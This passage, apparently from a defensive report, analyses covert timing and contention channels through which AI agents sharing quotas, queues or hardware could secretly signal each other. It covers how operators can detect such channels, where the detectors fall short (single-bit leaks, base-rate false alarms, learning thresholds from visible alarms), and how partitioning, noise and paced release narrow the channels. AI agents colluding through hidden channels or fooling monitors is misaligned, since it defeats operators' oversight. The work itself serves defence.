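| Packet or silence | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Copied gaps | 4% | 2% | 100% |
| JitterBug | 2% | 100% | 4% |

An operator would need both entropy tests, since each missed a channel that the other caught. The researchers set every cutoff to flag 1% of honest samples, so running both could flag up to 2%. (The cutoff printed for the first test on JitterBug would flag the average honest sample too. It is probably a misprint, since the scores are far apart, averaging 9.4 for JitterBug and 19.4 for honest traffic.)

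These tests would often be too slow for an agent platform. If A makes one request a minute, 2,000 gaps between requests take 33 hours to collect. In the earlier example, the noisy quota channel could send a 64-bit key in two hours and a single yes-or-no answer in five minutes. An agent's honest behaviour also changes with its task, so the operator would need a separate baseline for each kind of work.

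### Recurring contention between two programs

The detector in *CC-Hunter* (Chen and Venkataramani, 2014) looks for contention directly. In each short interval, it counts events such as one program waiting while another uses the processor's division unit. When a sender deliberately creates contention, a distinct group of intervals with many events appears.

The detector ignores intervals without contention and calculates what share of the rest belong to this busy group. The share was at least 90% in the covert channels and below 50% in ordinary programs. The detector then checks whether similar bursts recur over about 51 seconds. For the processor's cache, it records which program displaced whose data and looks for a repeating back-and-forth pattern.

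Chen and Venkataramani simulated a four-core processor with at least three other programs running, and tested channels from 0.1 to 1,000 bits a second. The slowest cache channel was hard to detect in windows of a tenth of a second, because each bit needed only a brief burst of activity, but it was visible in shorter windows.

The detector raised no false alarms on 128 pairs of ordinary programs chosen because they were likely to compete for the same hardware. But 128 pairs are too few to show that false alarms are very rare. If each pair had a 2.3% chance of causing one, a test of 128 pairs would still produce none about 5% of the time.

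This study is the closest of these to contention between agents because its detector tracks how two programs affect each other. However, it doesn't cover file locks or other software channels, and it needs extra hardware. *Towards a Better Indicator for Cache Timing Channels* (2019) explains that software monitors can't easily audit the timing of cache use. Timing is easier to audit on an agent platform because the gateway and job queue are software and can log which agent delayed which.

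### Comparison with a replayed run

In *Detecting Covert Timing Channels with Time-Deterministic Replay* (2014), Chen, Moore and colleagues recorded a program's inputs, replayed them to a trusted copy of the program on the same type of machine, and compared the timing of the outputs instead of looking for a suspicious pattern. An output that came later than it did in the replay could be part of a message.

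In a test on a file server, the replay reproduced the gaps between the server's messages to within 1.85%, and the log of inputs grew by only about 20 kilobytes a minute. The score used to compare detectors is the probability that a covert recording looks more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Replay scored 1.000 on all four channels tested. One of these sent a single bit every 100 packets, as a program leaking a password might. On that channel, four statistical tests scored between 0.532 and 0.813, including 0.638 for Gianvecchio and Wang's second entropy test.

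Replay would be less useful against an AI agent. It could show that someone had modified the agent's harness to delay requests, because the operator has a trusted copy of the harness. But if the model's outputs cause a burst of requests, the operator has no trusted outputs to compare them with. A replay that uses the recorded outputs will repeat the burst at the same moment, so it will show no discrepancy in timing.

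### Testing whether two agents' records are related

An operator can also compare A's record with B's. Suppose both agents do similar work every day for a month. A simple test would go as follows:

1. Divide each day into short periods. For each period, note A's load and something B chose to do, such as running a particular kind of search.
2. Measure how closely the two are related, allowing B a few minutes to respond.
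3. Match each of A's days with a random one of B's days, and measure again. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Raise an alarm if the real days show a stronger relationship than all 999 random matches.

If the two agents are unrelated and their days are interchangeable, the test raises a false alarm at most one time in 1,000. Gianvecchio and Wang used a simpler shuffle when designing their second entropy test, to check that it could tell real traffic from the same gaps between packets in random order. Shuffling whole days is better here because it preserves each agent's daily routine. If both agents start work at nine, they still do so after the shuffle, so their common start won't cause an alarm.

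This precaution doesn't rule out other innocent causes. Two agents working through the same client list may both become busy when they reach a large client. A provider outage can make every agent retry at once. Running the same test on agents that have similar tasks but share no resources helps identify such causes. If they show the same relationship, a contention channel probably isn't the cause.

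The test must also use B's choices rather than its delays, because the delays depend on A's load even when both agents are honest. Some choices, such as retrying a refused request, result from those delays too. If B receives a message but doesn't act on it during the test, the test can't detect the message from B's choices.

### Changing one agent's access at random

An experiment can rule out shared schedules and similar tasks as explanations. In each period, the operator could randomly assign A to the common quota or a separate one. Because the assignment doesn't depend on the agents' schedules or tasks, neither can explain a consistent difference in B's behaviour between the two conditions.

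Congestion could still explain it, because B waits less when A isn't using the shared quota. To distinguish congestion from communication, the operator can delay some of A's requests and add dummy ones, which scrambles the timing of A's load but keeps the average the same. An honest B would then face roughly the same congestion, but a B that was receiving messages from A would get nonsense.

The operator could also change what A knows. It could give A made-up contracts of similar length, only some of which mention a merger, and check whether B's behaviour depends on which version A received. This tests the whole path from A's secret to B's actions, whichever resource carries the signal. The two versions have to be equally demanding, because a difference in A's legitimate workload could also affect B.

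The number of trials needed depends on how strongly B reacts. Suppose B looks up one of the companies in 10% of tasks when A's contracts don't mention a merger, and in 50% when they do. About 20 tasks of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate rises only to 15%, the operator needs nearly 700 of each. These experiments are therefore practical for a few suspicious pairs, but not for every pair on a large platform. They may also fail if the agents recognize the made-up documents.

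### Why most alarms would be false

A platform with 1,000 agents has 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs of agents. Suppose one pair is using a channel, and the operator checks every pair once with a test that detects a real channel 90% of the time and raises a false alarm for only 0.1% of innocent pairs. The operator will get about 500 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones, so fewer than 0.2% of the alarms will be real.

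The operator can greatly reduce the number of pairs to check by testing only agents that aren't allowed to communicate with each other. Suppose 20 agents read confidential data, and they aren't allowed to communicate with 50 others that can send information outside the company. That leaves 20 × 50 = 1,000 pairs to check. If only a quarter of those pairs share a resource, 250 remain.

| Pairs tested | Number of pairs | False alarms per round | Share of alarms that are real |
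|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 499,500 | About 500 | 0.18% |
| Forbidden pairs | 1,000 | About 1 | 47% |
| Forbidden pairs that share a resource | 250 | About 0.25 | 78% |

This assumes that the pair using a channel is among those tested and uses it every round. If one of the 1,000 forbidden pairs uses a channel in only one round out of 100, fewer than 1% of the alarms will be real. Testing five resources separately could also produce up to five times as many false alarms.

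A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, an operator would have to test about 3,000 innocent pairs without a false alarm, far more than any of these studies had. Chen and Venkataramani's results don't rule out a rate of 2.3%, at which testing every pair would produce about 11,500 false alarms a round.

Testing single agents is easier than testing pairs because there are only 1,000 agents. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the tests would flag about ten honest agents a round, and the operator could then look more closely at the pairs that include a flagged agent. This approach would miss a sender whose own timing looks normal.

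A second test helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. If A and B always do similar tasks, comparing their records again won't clear them, but randomly changing A's access might. The operator could also respond to an alarm with a simple measure, such as giving the two agents separate quotas, and save detailed investigations for the strongest cases. *COTSknight*, by Yao, Fang and colleagues, combines monitoring and separation in this way for the processor's cache.

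### Slow signals and single bits

All the statistical tests need the channel to be used repeatedly. Suppose A sends one bit a day through a daily quota, and B visibly acts on every bit. Suppose also that in an innocent pair, one agent's action matches the other's load half the time by chance. After ten days, the guilty pair has matched every day, but so have about 490 innocent pairs out of 499,500. It takes 19 days for the expected number of innocent pairs that match every day to fall below one, and 26 days for it to fall below 0.01. Errors in the channel would increase the number of days needed.

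These tests can't detect a leak of a single bit. Chen and Venkataramani say their detector can't catch a leak that happens in one pass, and the slowest channel they tested, at 0.1 bits a second, was still six times as fast as the noiseless quota channel. The operator's best chance of catching a single damaging yes-or-no answer may be to notice that A did something its task didn't require, such as using up a quota for no apparent reason.

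### Monitoring built for AI agents

Some recent monitoring work deals specifically with agents, but it covers other routes or gives only general guidance. Metere's filter monitors the timing, size and rate of an agent's outgoing messages. His list of 16 ways to hide information doesn't include changing the load on a shared resource, which A could do without sending any message that the filter would inspect. The filter's statistical stages can first run in an audit mode, where they only learn what normal traffic looks like. An operator could run a contention detector the same way to measure its false alarms before letting it block anything.

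*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats in nine categories, one of which is timing and monitoring. It scores 16 security frameworks on how well they address these threats and finds that none covers most of any category. This suggests that operators can't rely on existing guidance to tell them what to monitor, but the comparison doesn't measure how well any detector works.

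Transcripts can fill some of the gaps in telemetry. If agent A's reasoning mentions a plan to use up the quota as a signal, the operator can see it without a statistical test. If the telemetry shows an odd burst, the transcript from around that time may show an ordinary cause, such as A repeatedly retrying a failed download.

### Telemetry that agents can read

The detailed records that an operator needs to find a channel are also a risk, because agents that can read them could use them as a faster channel than the quota. In the earlier quota example, B could distinguish 12 levels of use, or 3.6 bits a minute, because other agents' requests blurred the total. If B could read A's own request count, A could signal with every value from 0 to 880, which is about 9.8 bits a minute with no errors.

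Chen and Venkataramani anticipated this problem and let only authorized users, normally system administrators, read their detector's data. An agent platform needs a similar rule, which should also cover any AI agent that helps the operator analyse the telemetry, since that agent could pass on what it reads.

The operator's response to an alarm can also leak information. If agent A can trigger an alarm at will and agent B can see that the platform has suspended A, A can send B one bit. Visible responses would also let the agents learn by trial and error which patterns trigger the detector. The operator can reduce both risks by hiding alarms from the agents and varying how soon the platform acts on them.

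## How partitioning closes channels, and what it costs

An operator who can't reliably detect a channel can try to remove it by partitioning, which gives each agent or group a fixed share of a resource that no other agent's demand can change. Partitioning requires no knowledge of the agents' code and stops even a one-bit message. But one agent's unused capacity stays idle while others wait, and for agents' sandboxes the waste can be large.

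### The test a partition must pass

Partitioning closes the channel from Agent A to Agent B if changing only A's demand has no effect on anything B observes. B's observations include results, error messages and counters, and when each arrives.

This is a form of noninterference, a condition that Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined for computer systems in general. Take any sequence w of commands from all the users of a system, and delete A's commands to get a shorter sequence w′. A does not interfere with B if, for every possible w,

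output to B after w = output to B after w′

According to SRI, the research institute where it was developed, noninterference later provided a formal basis for military policies with several levels of secrecy. The condition applies in one direction at a time, so a partition that hides A's demand from B satisfies it even if B's demand affects A.

Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, started from a similar idea, that each user of a shared computer should see only what a private machine would have shown them. But he weakened the definition because users who take turns on one machine affect how long each other waits. He recognized that this creates a channel if a user can sense the rate of service, but thought that a simple security kernel couldn't exclude it. His final definition therefore ignores how long each output lasts. Suppose B checks its job every minute and sees "waiting, waiting,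 waiting, done" when A is busy and "waiting, done" when A is idle. The two records are identical once the repeats are removed, so the shared queue meets Rushby's definition, and an operator concerned about contention has to keep the repeats to detect the difference.

Goguen and Meseguer's definition also holds the other users' commands fixed, so it can miss an indirect route. Suppose A shares workers with a third agent, C, and C shares a model quota with B. When A delays C, C makes fewer model requests and B has more quota left. To detect this route, the operator has to vary A's demand while letting C react as it normally would. B's observations will differ somewhat from run to run anyway, so the operator needs many runs at each level of demand.

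### Fixed shares for each resource

| Resource | A partition that can pass | A mistake that makes it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model quota | A fixed allowance for each agent at the gateway, with a total below the provider's limit | The provider applies its limit over a shorter period than the gateway does |
| Job queue | Workers that run only B's jobs | Reserving slots for B on a worker that also runs A's jobs, so both use one processor |
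| Database | A separate server, or a copy for A to read | Two databases on one server |
| Locks | A private set of lock names for each agent | A common list of locks, or a lock table that A can fill |
| Machines | A fixed pool for each agent | Separate autoscalers that draw on one reserve of machines |

The model quota needs the most care because the platform doesn't control the limit above it. Suppose the provider allows 1,000 requests a minute, and the gateway gives each of ten agents 90. The total is 900, but Anthropic, for example, may enforce a per-minute limit second by second. If all ten agents sent their requests in the first few seconds, the provider would refuse some of them, and whether B's requests were refused would depend on A's. The gateway can prevent this by also limiting each agent to about 1.5 requests a second. It has to divide the token limit in the same way, count each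 agent's retries against its own share, and remove the provider's quota headers.

A copy of the database lets A read without querying the server that B uses. The copy has to refresh on a fixed schedule, because a refresh that waits for A's queries to finish could delay the main server. The drawback is that A may read stale data, as in the multilevel databases described earlier.

A platform can easily make lock names private by putting the agent's name in front of every lock name, so that A's "invoice-7" and B's "invoice-7" become different locks. But separate locks don't prevent A and B from editing the same invoice at once, so private names only work for objects that the agents don't share. If both must edit one document, each can work on a private copy, and a person or a trusted program can merge the changes.

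### Why borrowing fails

Most schemes for dividing resources guarantee each agent a minimum. A partition also needs a maximum that doesn't depend on anyone else.

Suppose A and B each have 50 requests a minute, and either can use what the other leaves, much as Anthropic's workspaces can. If B tries to make 60, it learns whether A has used more than 40. To close this channel, the gateway has to refuse B's 51st request even when A's half of the quota is unused, which will look like a fault to anyone who doesn't know the reason. Letting A use B's unused share is safe if B can reclaim it instantly, since A's demand then never reduces what B gets.

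Several other common arrangements fail for related reasons:

- **Priority queues.** As explained earlier, these can pass only if B outranks A and the scheduler can interrupt A's jobs without delaying B.
- **A shared parent limit.** Ten agents with 200 requests a minute each can't all use their allowance under an account limit of 1,000.
- **A common budget.** Separate request limits don't help if A can spend the money that pays for B's requests.
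- **Fair-share schedulers.** With four agents active, each gets a quarter of the capacity. When A becomes the fifth, B's share drops to a fifth.

Fair sharing makes the signal smaller as more agents become active. It also stops A from taking the whole resource, which is usually its designers' goal.

### Two documented examples

The way Kubernetes protects its API server, the program through which users and software control a cluster, shows the difference between fairness and isolation. Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness* describes how requests are sorted into priority levels, each with a number of "seats", or requests that the server handles at once. According to the document, requests at different levels "cannot starve each other".

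However, the levels can lend seats to each other. Suppose A and B are at different levels with 100 seats each. A's level may lend up to 50 seats, and B's may borrow up to 50 but not lend any. The limit on B's level can then be anything from 100 to 150, depending on recent demand at A's level. In release 1.25 and earlier, these limits stayed fixed, so an upgrade could reopen a channel that an operator thought was closed. Setting the lending and borrowing percentages to zero would make the limits constant again, but both levels would still use the same API server.

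In the suggested configuration, agents running in pods with ordinary service accounts share one priority level. Within a level, the server assigns each stream of requests a random handful of queues. With 64 queues and handfuls of eight, the chance that heavy streams crowd out a given light one is about 0.05% with four heavy streams and 36% with sixteen. Even a stream with its own queue still competes with the others for the same seats. The goal in Kubernetes is that a client flooding the server ideally won't have "much measurable impact" on other clients, which is sensible for reliability but too weak for confinement.

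Amazon's guidance for agents comes closer to partitioning. AWS recommends separate runtimes for agents with different levels of urgency, but A and B could both be background agents on the same runtime. AWS also sells Provisioned Throughput, a fixed amount of model capacity with predictable latency, which would help separate A and B if they don't draw on the same purchase.

One of AWS's recommendations could create a new channel. It is to combine measures such as queue depth and token use into a contention score, and deny tools to low-priority agents when the score crosses a threshold. If A can push the score over the threshold and B has low priority, B will see its tools stop working.

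### The price of splitting a queue

Queueing theory gives a simple estimate of what partitioning costs. Suppose jobs arrive at random at an average rate of λ, and one server completes them at an average rate of 10m, with exponentially distributed job lengths. This is the M/M/1 queue, in which a job spends on average

1 / (10m − λ)

waiting and running. Now replace the server with ten separate ones, each a tenth as fast and receiving a tenth of the jobs. The average becomes

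1 / (m − λ/10) = 10 / (10m − λ)

which is ten times as long. If the single server can complete ten jobs a minute and eight arrive, the average job takes 30 seconds. After the split, it takes five minutes. Each job runs ten times more slowly, and also waits ten times longer because it can't use another agent's idle server. To get back to 30 seconds, the operator would need 2.8 times the total capacity.

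This overstates the loss on platforms that already have many workers, because a single job can't use all of them at once. With ten workers that each average one job a minute, and the same eight arrivals a minute, a job in a shared queue takes an average of 72 seconds from arrival to completion. Giving each agent its own worker raises that to five minutes, and the average wait before a job starts rises from 12 seconds to four minutes.

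The figures also assume equal loads. If two groups each get capacity for five jobs a minute, but one submits six and the other two, the first group's backlog will keep growing while the second has capacity to spare. The operator can resize the shares, but if the platform does this automatically in response to a group's demand, it is lending capacity again, but more slowly. A resizing schedule fixed in advance doesn't have this problem.

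### Partitioning by trust group

The operator doesn't have to separate every agent because, under Kemmerer's rule, agents that are already allowed to exchange messages can share a pool. If the ten agents in the example form two such groups of five with equal loads, most of the penalty from partitioning disappears.

| Arrangement | One fast server, split equally | Ten equal workers |
|---|---|---|
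| One common pool | 30 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Two groups of five agents | 1 minute | 93 seconds |
| Ten separate agents | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

In the running example, the agents that read one client's contracts could form one group, and those that can send information outside the company could form another. Every pair of agents in a group must be allowed to communicate in both directions, because a common pool connects them directly. If A may talk to C and C may talk to B, but A may not talk to B, the three should not all share a pool. C could still pass A's message to B, but only by a route that the operator can inspect.

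### What reservation costs for agents' sandboxes

Agents' demand for computing resources comes in bursts, which makes fixed shares wasteful. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 runs of coding agents in containers on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. An agent typically needed about 185 megabytes between tool calls, but commands such as software tests could raise this to 2–4 gigabytes for a second or two. In the most extreme task, peak memory use was 15.4 times the average.

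If the operator reserves enough memory for each agent's peak, the machine holds only 32 to 64 agents, and its processors are less than 36% busy. Zheng and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the reserved memory goes to waste. If the operator reserves only enough for each agent's average use, the operating system may kill an agent's process during a burst and destroy its work. Past use is a poor guide to how much to reserve, since peak memory ranged from 197 megabytes to four gigabytes across tasks, and three runs of one task took 222, 259 and 402 seconds.

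The system in *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shares a machine among sandboxes and achieved 3.8 to 10 times the throughput of strict reservation in tests with coding and scientific tasks. It delays a tool call until the machine has enough free capacity to run the command at normal speed. Li and colleagues argue that an agent can't distinguish this delay from slow inference. The agent may be unable to identify the cause, but the length of the delay still depends on what other agents are doing, so the system fails the test if B has a timestamp.

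The effect on the total bill depends on the model. In a coding benchmark, processor time and memory made up 16.4% of the cost of running GPT-6 Sol and 74.2% of the cost of running the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. If those figures are for reserved sandboxes, and a tenfold gain in throughput cuts sandbox costs by 90%, sharing would save about 15% of the total with Sol and 67% with Luna. Strict reservation is therefore much easier to justify for agents that use expensive models.

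Partitioning also benefits honest agents. Li and colleagues found that contention could raise or lower an agent's score on performance-tuning tasks, because the agent relied on timings that other sandboxes had distorted.

Proposals for agent operating systems contain some of the necessary parts. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) suggests putting each agent, or class of agents, in its own Linux control group with processor shares, quotas and priorities. Shares alone fail the test because Linux lets a busy group use what the others leave. Quotas come closer to passing if they total no more than the machine's capacity, but exactly when B runs may still depend on A. *AgenticOS* proposes allocating most resources when an agent starts and scheduling processor time in deterministic slices, but reports no measurements.

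### Time protection in the seL4 kernel

The most thorough measurements come from an operating system kernel. seL4 is a very small kernel with mathematical proofs that it keeps programs' data apart. Those proofs don't cover timing. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, modified seL4 to separate groups of programs, called domains, in time as well. Their design divides the large caches between domains and adds five requirements for the kernel:

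1. When a processor core passes from one domain to another, clear the core's own caches and similar state.
2. Give each domain its own copy of the kernel.
3. Make access to any remaining shared kernel data predictable in time.
4. Make the clearing always take as long as its worst case.
5. Keep interrupts that belong to one domain out of another's time slice.

A memory address determines where in the cache its data can go, so the kernel divides the cache by giving each domain memory whose addresses map to a different part of it.

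The second requirement shows how easily a partition can leave something shared. Ge and colleagues first separated the programs' own memory but let them share a kernel. The sender made different requests to the kernel, and the receiver detected which parts of the cache the kernel had used. This channel carried 0.79 bits every two milliseconds, or 395 bits a second. When each program had a separate copy of the kernel, the channel carried only about 0.0006 bits per attempt.

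Ge and colleagues call any channel that carries less than 0.001 bits per attempt closed or negligible. But at 500 attempts a second, a channel that carries 0.0006 bits per attempt leaks 0.3 bits a second, which is above Gligor's threshold of 0.1. The 0.0006 bits is also more than they would expect from sampling noise alone. A leak they call negligible may still be large enough to reveal a single yes-or-no secret.

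One channel, through the second-level cache, clearly stayed open on the Intel processor. It carried 2.7 bits per measurement before protection and 0.05 after. Ge and colleagues attribute the remaining leak to the prefetcher, which loads data before a program needs it. Turning the prefetcher off reduced the leak to 0.006 bits.

The measured slowdown was small. With half the cache, most test programs ran less than 2% slower on the Intel processor and less than 1% slower on an Arm one. When selected programs shared a core with a hostile program under full protection, the largest slowdown was 5.5%. One ran up to 5.8% faster because the hostile program could no longer displace its data from the cache. But the hostile program was always busy, so these figures leave out the main overhead of a fixed time slice, which is the time lost when its owner has nothing to run.

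The kernel could separate only the resources that the hardware let it control. The Intel processor had no instruction that cleared only the smallest caches, so Ge and colleagues had to displace their contents by loading other data, which relies on undocumented behaviour. They also left out the memory bus, which they thought current hardware probably couldn't partition. To confine a program that leaks deliberately, they had to run only one domain at a time on the whole machine. On a machine with 24 cores, a domain that needs one core would leave 23 idle during its time slice.

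Later work on proofs depends on hardware in the same way. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argues that a proof is possible for processors that meet a contract specifying how software can control their hidden state. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) builds on seL4's existing proofs, which assume that each domain gets fixed time slices in rotation.

### What remains shared

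An agent platform depends on layers below it in the same way, and its operator usually controls even fewer of them. The first is the model provider, which may run A's and B's requests on the same machines even if separate accounts give them separate quotas. Reserved model capacity reduces this dependence, but the customer has to trust the provider's description of what the reservation covers. In the November 2026 test described earlier, two models exchanged information because they shared an inference server.

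The platform's control plane, the software that starts agents and assigns their work, also remains shared. A and B may have separate workers but rely on the same scheduler to start their jobs, the same gateway to forward requests and the same service to check credentials. If A floods any of these, B may have to wait. Kubernetes exempts some requests from its limits so that a bad configuration can't lock administrators out. An operator could run a complete, separate control plane for each trust group, but would then have to maintain several systems.

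Finally, agents in separate containers or virtual machines may still share processors, memory and disks. Putting them on separate physical machines removes those channels, and an operator who uses trust groups needs only one set of machines per group. If A and B can run their own code, the operator should separate the hardware before dividing the model quota, because the hardware channels are much faster. If they can only call tools, the operator should partition the quota and the job queue first.

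## How randomizing and delaying responses slows channels

Some sharing survives most partitions, because Agents A and B may still depend on one gateway or one model provider. The operator can then make what B observes less informative. Suppose B submits jobs and A can lengthen B's wait. Four measures would make A's signal harder to read:

- **Random noise.** The gateway adds a random delay to each of B's results, so B can't tell whether A or the gateway made it wait.
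- **Coarse clocks.** The platform shows B the time only to the nearest minute, so B can't measure a wait of a few seconds.
- **Fixed release times.** The gateway holds each result until the next full minute. B gets it at the same moment whether the job took 20 seconds or 50.
- **Random assignment.** The platform picks a queue at random for each job, so A often slows down a queue that B isn't using.

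Delays and coarse clocks don't hide a refused request or a lock error, which B can read without timing anything. To hide those, the gateway would have to retry the request itself and return only the eventual result.

### Why noise alone doesn't close a channel

Suppose A can add one second to B's wait, and random noise makes the wait vary with a standard deviation of five seconds. B can learn almost nothing from one observation. But if A repeats the signal and the noise is independent each time, B can average its observations. The standard error of the average after n observations is 5/√n seconds, which is a quarter of a second after 400. If B knows its usual wait and sets a threshold half a second above it, the threshold is two standard errors from the expected average, with or without A's delay, and B misreads the signal about 2% of the time.

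With noise of standard deviation σ and a signal of d seconds, B needs

n = (4σ/d)²

observations for the same error rate. Doubling the noise quadruples the number, but so does halving the signal. If A can cause a 20-second delay, one observation is enough. Linux's randomized limit on TCP challenges had this weakness.

At one observation a minute, 400 observations take 6 hours and 40 minutes, so a single yes or no would still get through overnight. The channel could carry about 10 bits a day with a good code instead of simple repetition, according to the standard formula for normally distributed noise. At that rate, sending one of Gligor's 64-bit keys would take about six days, long after the key had expired.

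The shape of the noise matters as well as its size. A gateway can only add delay, so a simple choice is an exponential distribution, in which short delays are the most common. With a mean of five seconds, its standard deviation is also five seconds. But B can now detect A's signal without averaging its waits. About 18% of waits are normally less than a second above the minimum, but none are if A adds a second to every wait. If B sees no such short wait in twenty observations, it can conclude that A is signaling, with an error of about 2%. This method fails if the rest of B's wait also varies, as it usually does when a model is producing the answer, but an operator should measure that variation before relying on it.

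### Fuzzy time in the VAX security kernel

Hu (1992) described fuzzy time, the defence with randomly spaced clock ticks mentioned earlier. Digital Equipment Corporation, where Hu was an engineer, implemented it in the VAX security kernel, virtual-machine software designed to meet A1, the Orange Book's highest class. The worst channel used the memory bus. A program could flood the bus for a millisecond to send a 1 or leave it alone to send a 0, which gave more than 1,000 bits a second.

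Under fuzzy time, the kernel delayed events that a program could use as a clock, such as the completion of a disk request, until the next tick, and ticks averaged 20 milliseconds apart. It also rounded the system time to a tenth of a second. The receiver could read about 50 signals a second instead of 1,000. A sender could compensate by using more levels per signal, but doubling the number of levels adds only one bit per signal.

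Hu reported that the bus channel then carried less than 10 bits a second. According to Gray, that figure came from building and timing a sender and a receiver, so it is one team's result rather than an upper limit. Trostle (1993) analysed a model of a fuzzy-time system with the same 20-millisecond average and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits a second. The abstract doesn't identify this channel as the bus channel, so the two results may not conflict, but the prediction is a good reason not to treat 10 bits a second as the limit for the whole system.

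Fuzzy time's measured overhead was 5–6% of processor use on benchmarks that ran several programs at once. Gray points out that nobody had analysed response times, although each disk request waited for one tick on the way out and another on the way back. Fuzzy time also used so much random data that the designers settled for a weaker random number generator, and anyone who could predict the ticks could undo much of the defence.

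Newer hardware makes clocks harder to control. Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011), in *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*, considered the same approach for cloud virtual machines, where programs can read the processor's cycle counter. In the running example, B can get the time more simply, because it has web access and web servers routinely include the time in their responses. Rounding the platform's timestamps would therefore do little to stop B from telling the time unless the gateway also removed or rounded the times in web responses.

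### The Pump

B may have to send its web research to A and wait for confirmation that it arrived. If A controls when the confirmation comes, A can signal to B by varying the delay. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes the Pump, a device the US Naval Research Laboratory designed for this situation. The Pump sits between a sender with low clearance, here B, and a receiver with high clearance, here A.

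The Pump stores B's messages in a buffer and confirms them itself, while A collects them at its own pace. The buffer alone doesn't close the channel, because A could stop collecting until the buffer filled, and every further confirmation would then have to wait until A made room. Kang and Moskowitz put the worst case at one bit per shortest possible confirmation time, or one bit a second if that time is a second.

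So the Pump also adds a random delay to each confirmation and adjusts the average delay to match A's recent pace. If A has lately taken ten seconds per message, B's confirmations take about ten seconds too. The buffer then seldom fills, and an honest B loses little because it couldn't have outpaced A for long. If A is dishonest, it has to slow down for many messages in a row to move the average, and that slowdown delays its own later signals.

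Kang and Moskowitz wanted noise with no upper limit. If the noise never exceeded 20 seconds, A could hold back a confirmation for longer than that, and B would know for certain that A had caused the delay. (In practice, a timeout eventually has to end the wait.) Many distributions have no upper limit. Kang and Moskowitz chose the exponential because it makes the channel's capacity relatively easy to analyse.

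With the noise, they estimate that the capacity is at most 1/n of the earlier worst case, where n is the number of messages the buffer holds and the moving average covers at least n messages. A buffer of 100 messages would reduce one bit a second to at most 0.01 bits a second, or 36 bits an hour. They reached this limit by considering three strategies the sender could use. For the hardest, in which A signals only by changing the average delay, they judge that the limit holds but do not prove it.

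The 1993 paper claims almost no loss of performance in honest use but includes no measurements. The laboratory later built the device, according to *The Pump*, a history of the project by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck. In another paper, Moskowitz and Kang found that a standard queueing model underestimates how large the buffer must be. The Pump would suit passing reports between agents, but it has no effect on a quota or worker pool that they share.

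### Releasing results on a schedule

Random delays are an inefficient way for a platform to use waiting time. Giles and Hajek (2002), in *An information-theoretic and game-theoretic study of timing channels*, treat the defence as a game. A sender chooses when its packets leave, and a "jammer" delays them to destroy as much information as it can. The jammer is limited by a maximum delay, an average delay or a maximum number of packets in storage. They report that jammers do well by releasing packets in batches at regular intervals.

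Against a jammer with a limit on delay or storage, the sender does well to send its packets in regular batches too. Giles (2000) adds in *An Information-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Study of Timing Channels*, the thesis behind this work, that batches at random times do well against a jammer limited only in its average delay. As with the accumulate-and-serve policy described earlier, A can still signal with the number of packets in each batch. To hide that signal, the gateway has to send the same number every time, using dummy packets to make up any shortfall.

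The model concerns packets that the sender itself sends, whereas in a contention channel A signals by delaying B's jobs. Fixed release times can amplify that signal. Suppose the gateway releases results on the full minute, and B times a job to finish at 12:00:59. If A delays the job by two seconds, B gets the result a minute later, at 12:02:00 instead of 12:01:00.

The gateway can hide delays caused by A by returning each of B's results at a fixed time after the request. If B's calls normally take 8 to 20 seconds, that time could be exactly 30 seconds. B then can't detect a delay of up to 10 seconds, however often A repeats it. A can signal B only by pushing a call past 30 seconds, and the operator can look for calls that miss that deadline.

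What should the gateway do when a call does miss it? Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, show that a system can delay its outputs so that their timing stays within any chosen limit on leakage, in exchange for slower service. A simple schedule of this kind works as follows:

1. The gateway promises B a result every ten seconds.
2. If a result is ready early, the gateway holds it until it is due.
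3. If no result is ready when one is due, B sees a gap. The gateway doubles the interval to 20 seconds and carries on.
4. After each further miss, it doubles the interval again.

As long as B always has work waiting, all it can learn from the timing is which due times the gateway missed. Let q be the first interval and T the total time. Because each miss takes twice as long as the one before, T seconds have room for at most log₂(T/q + 1) misses. Each miss falls on one of at most T/q due times or doesn't happen. Multiplying the number of misses by the bits needed to place each one gives

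leakage ≤ (log₂(T/q + 1))² bits

For q = 10 seconds, that is about 171 bits in the first day and 252 in the first week. A yes-or-no signal every ten seconds would carry 8,640 bits a day. The long-run rate falls towards zero, so the channel has no capacity by the usual measure. But A can still signal a yes within ten seconds by causing the first miss.

The schedule also works poorly when jobs vary in length. A single 30-minute job would cause seven misses, and its result would arrive after about 42 minutes. B's later results would then come 21 minutes apart, even if each took seconds to produce. The gateway could keep separate schedules for short and long jobs, or speed up again after a quiet period, but each extra schedule or restart gives A more ways to signal. In *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, Zhang, Askarov and Myers studied systems that interact with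 their users, which are closer to an agent waiting for its tool calls.

Pacing works best when the operator knows which outputs need it. *Plugging Side-Channel Leaks with Timing Information Flow Control* (2012) proposes labels that record whose information may leak through the timing of a message or process. It combines these labels with deterministic execution and queues that pace output. An agent platform could use such labels to delay only the results that depend on A's load.

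### Random assignment to queues and workers

Suppose the platform has ten queues and assigns every job to one at random. A sends a yes by filling the queue its job lands in, and B notices only if its own job lands in the same queue, which happens a tenth of the time. With one attempt a minute and no other noise, the channel's capacity falls from 60 bits an hour to about 3.3. But if A keeps sending yes for half an hour, B has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once.

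This assumes that A can fill only one queue. If A can submit 20 jobs at once and each queue has one worker, at least one job will land in B's queue 88% of the time. Random assignment therefore needs a limit on how many jobs each agent can have waiting.

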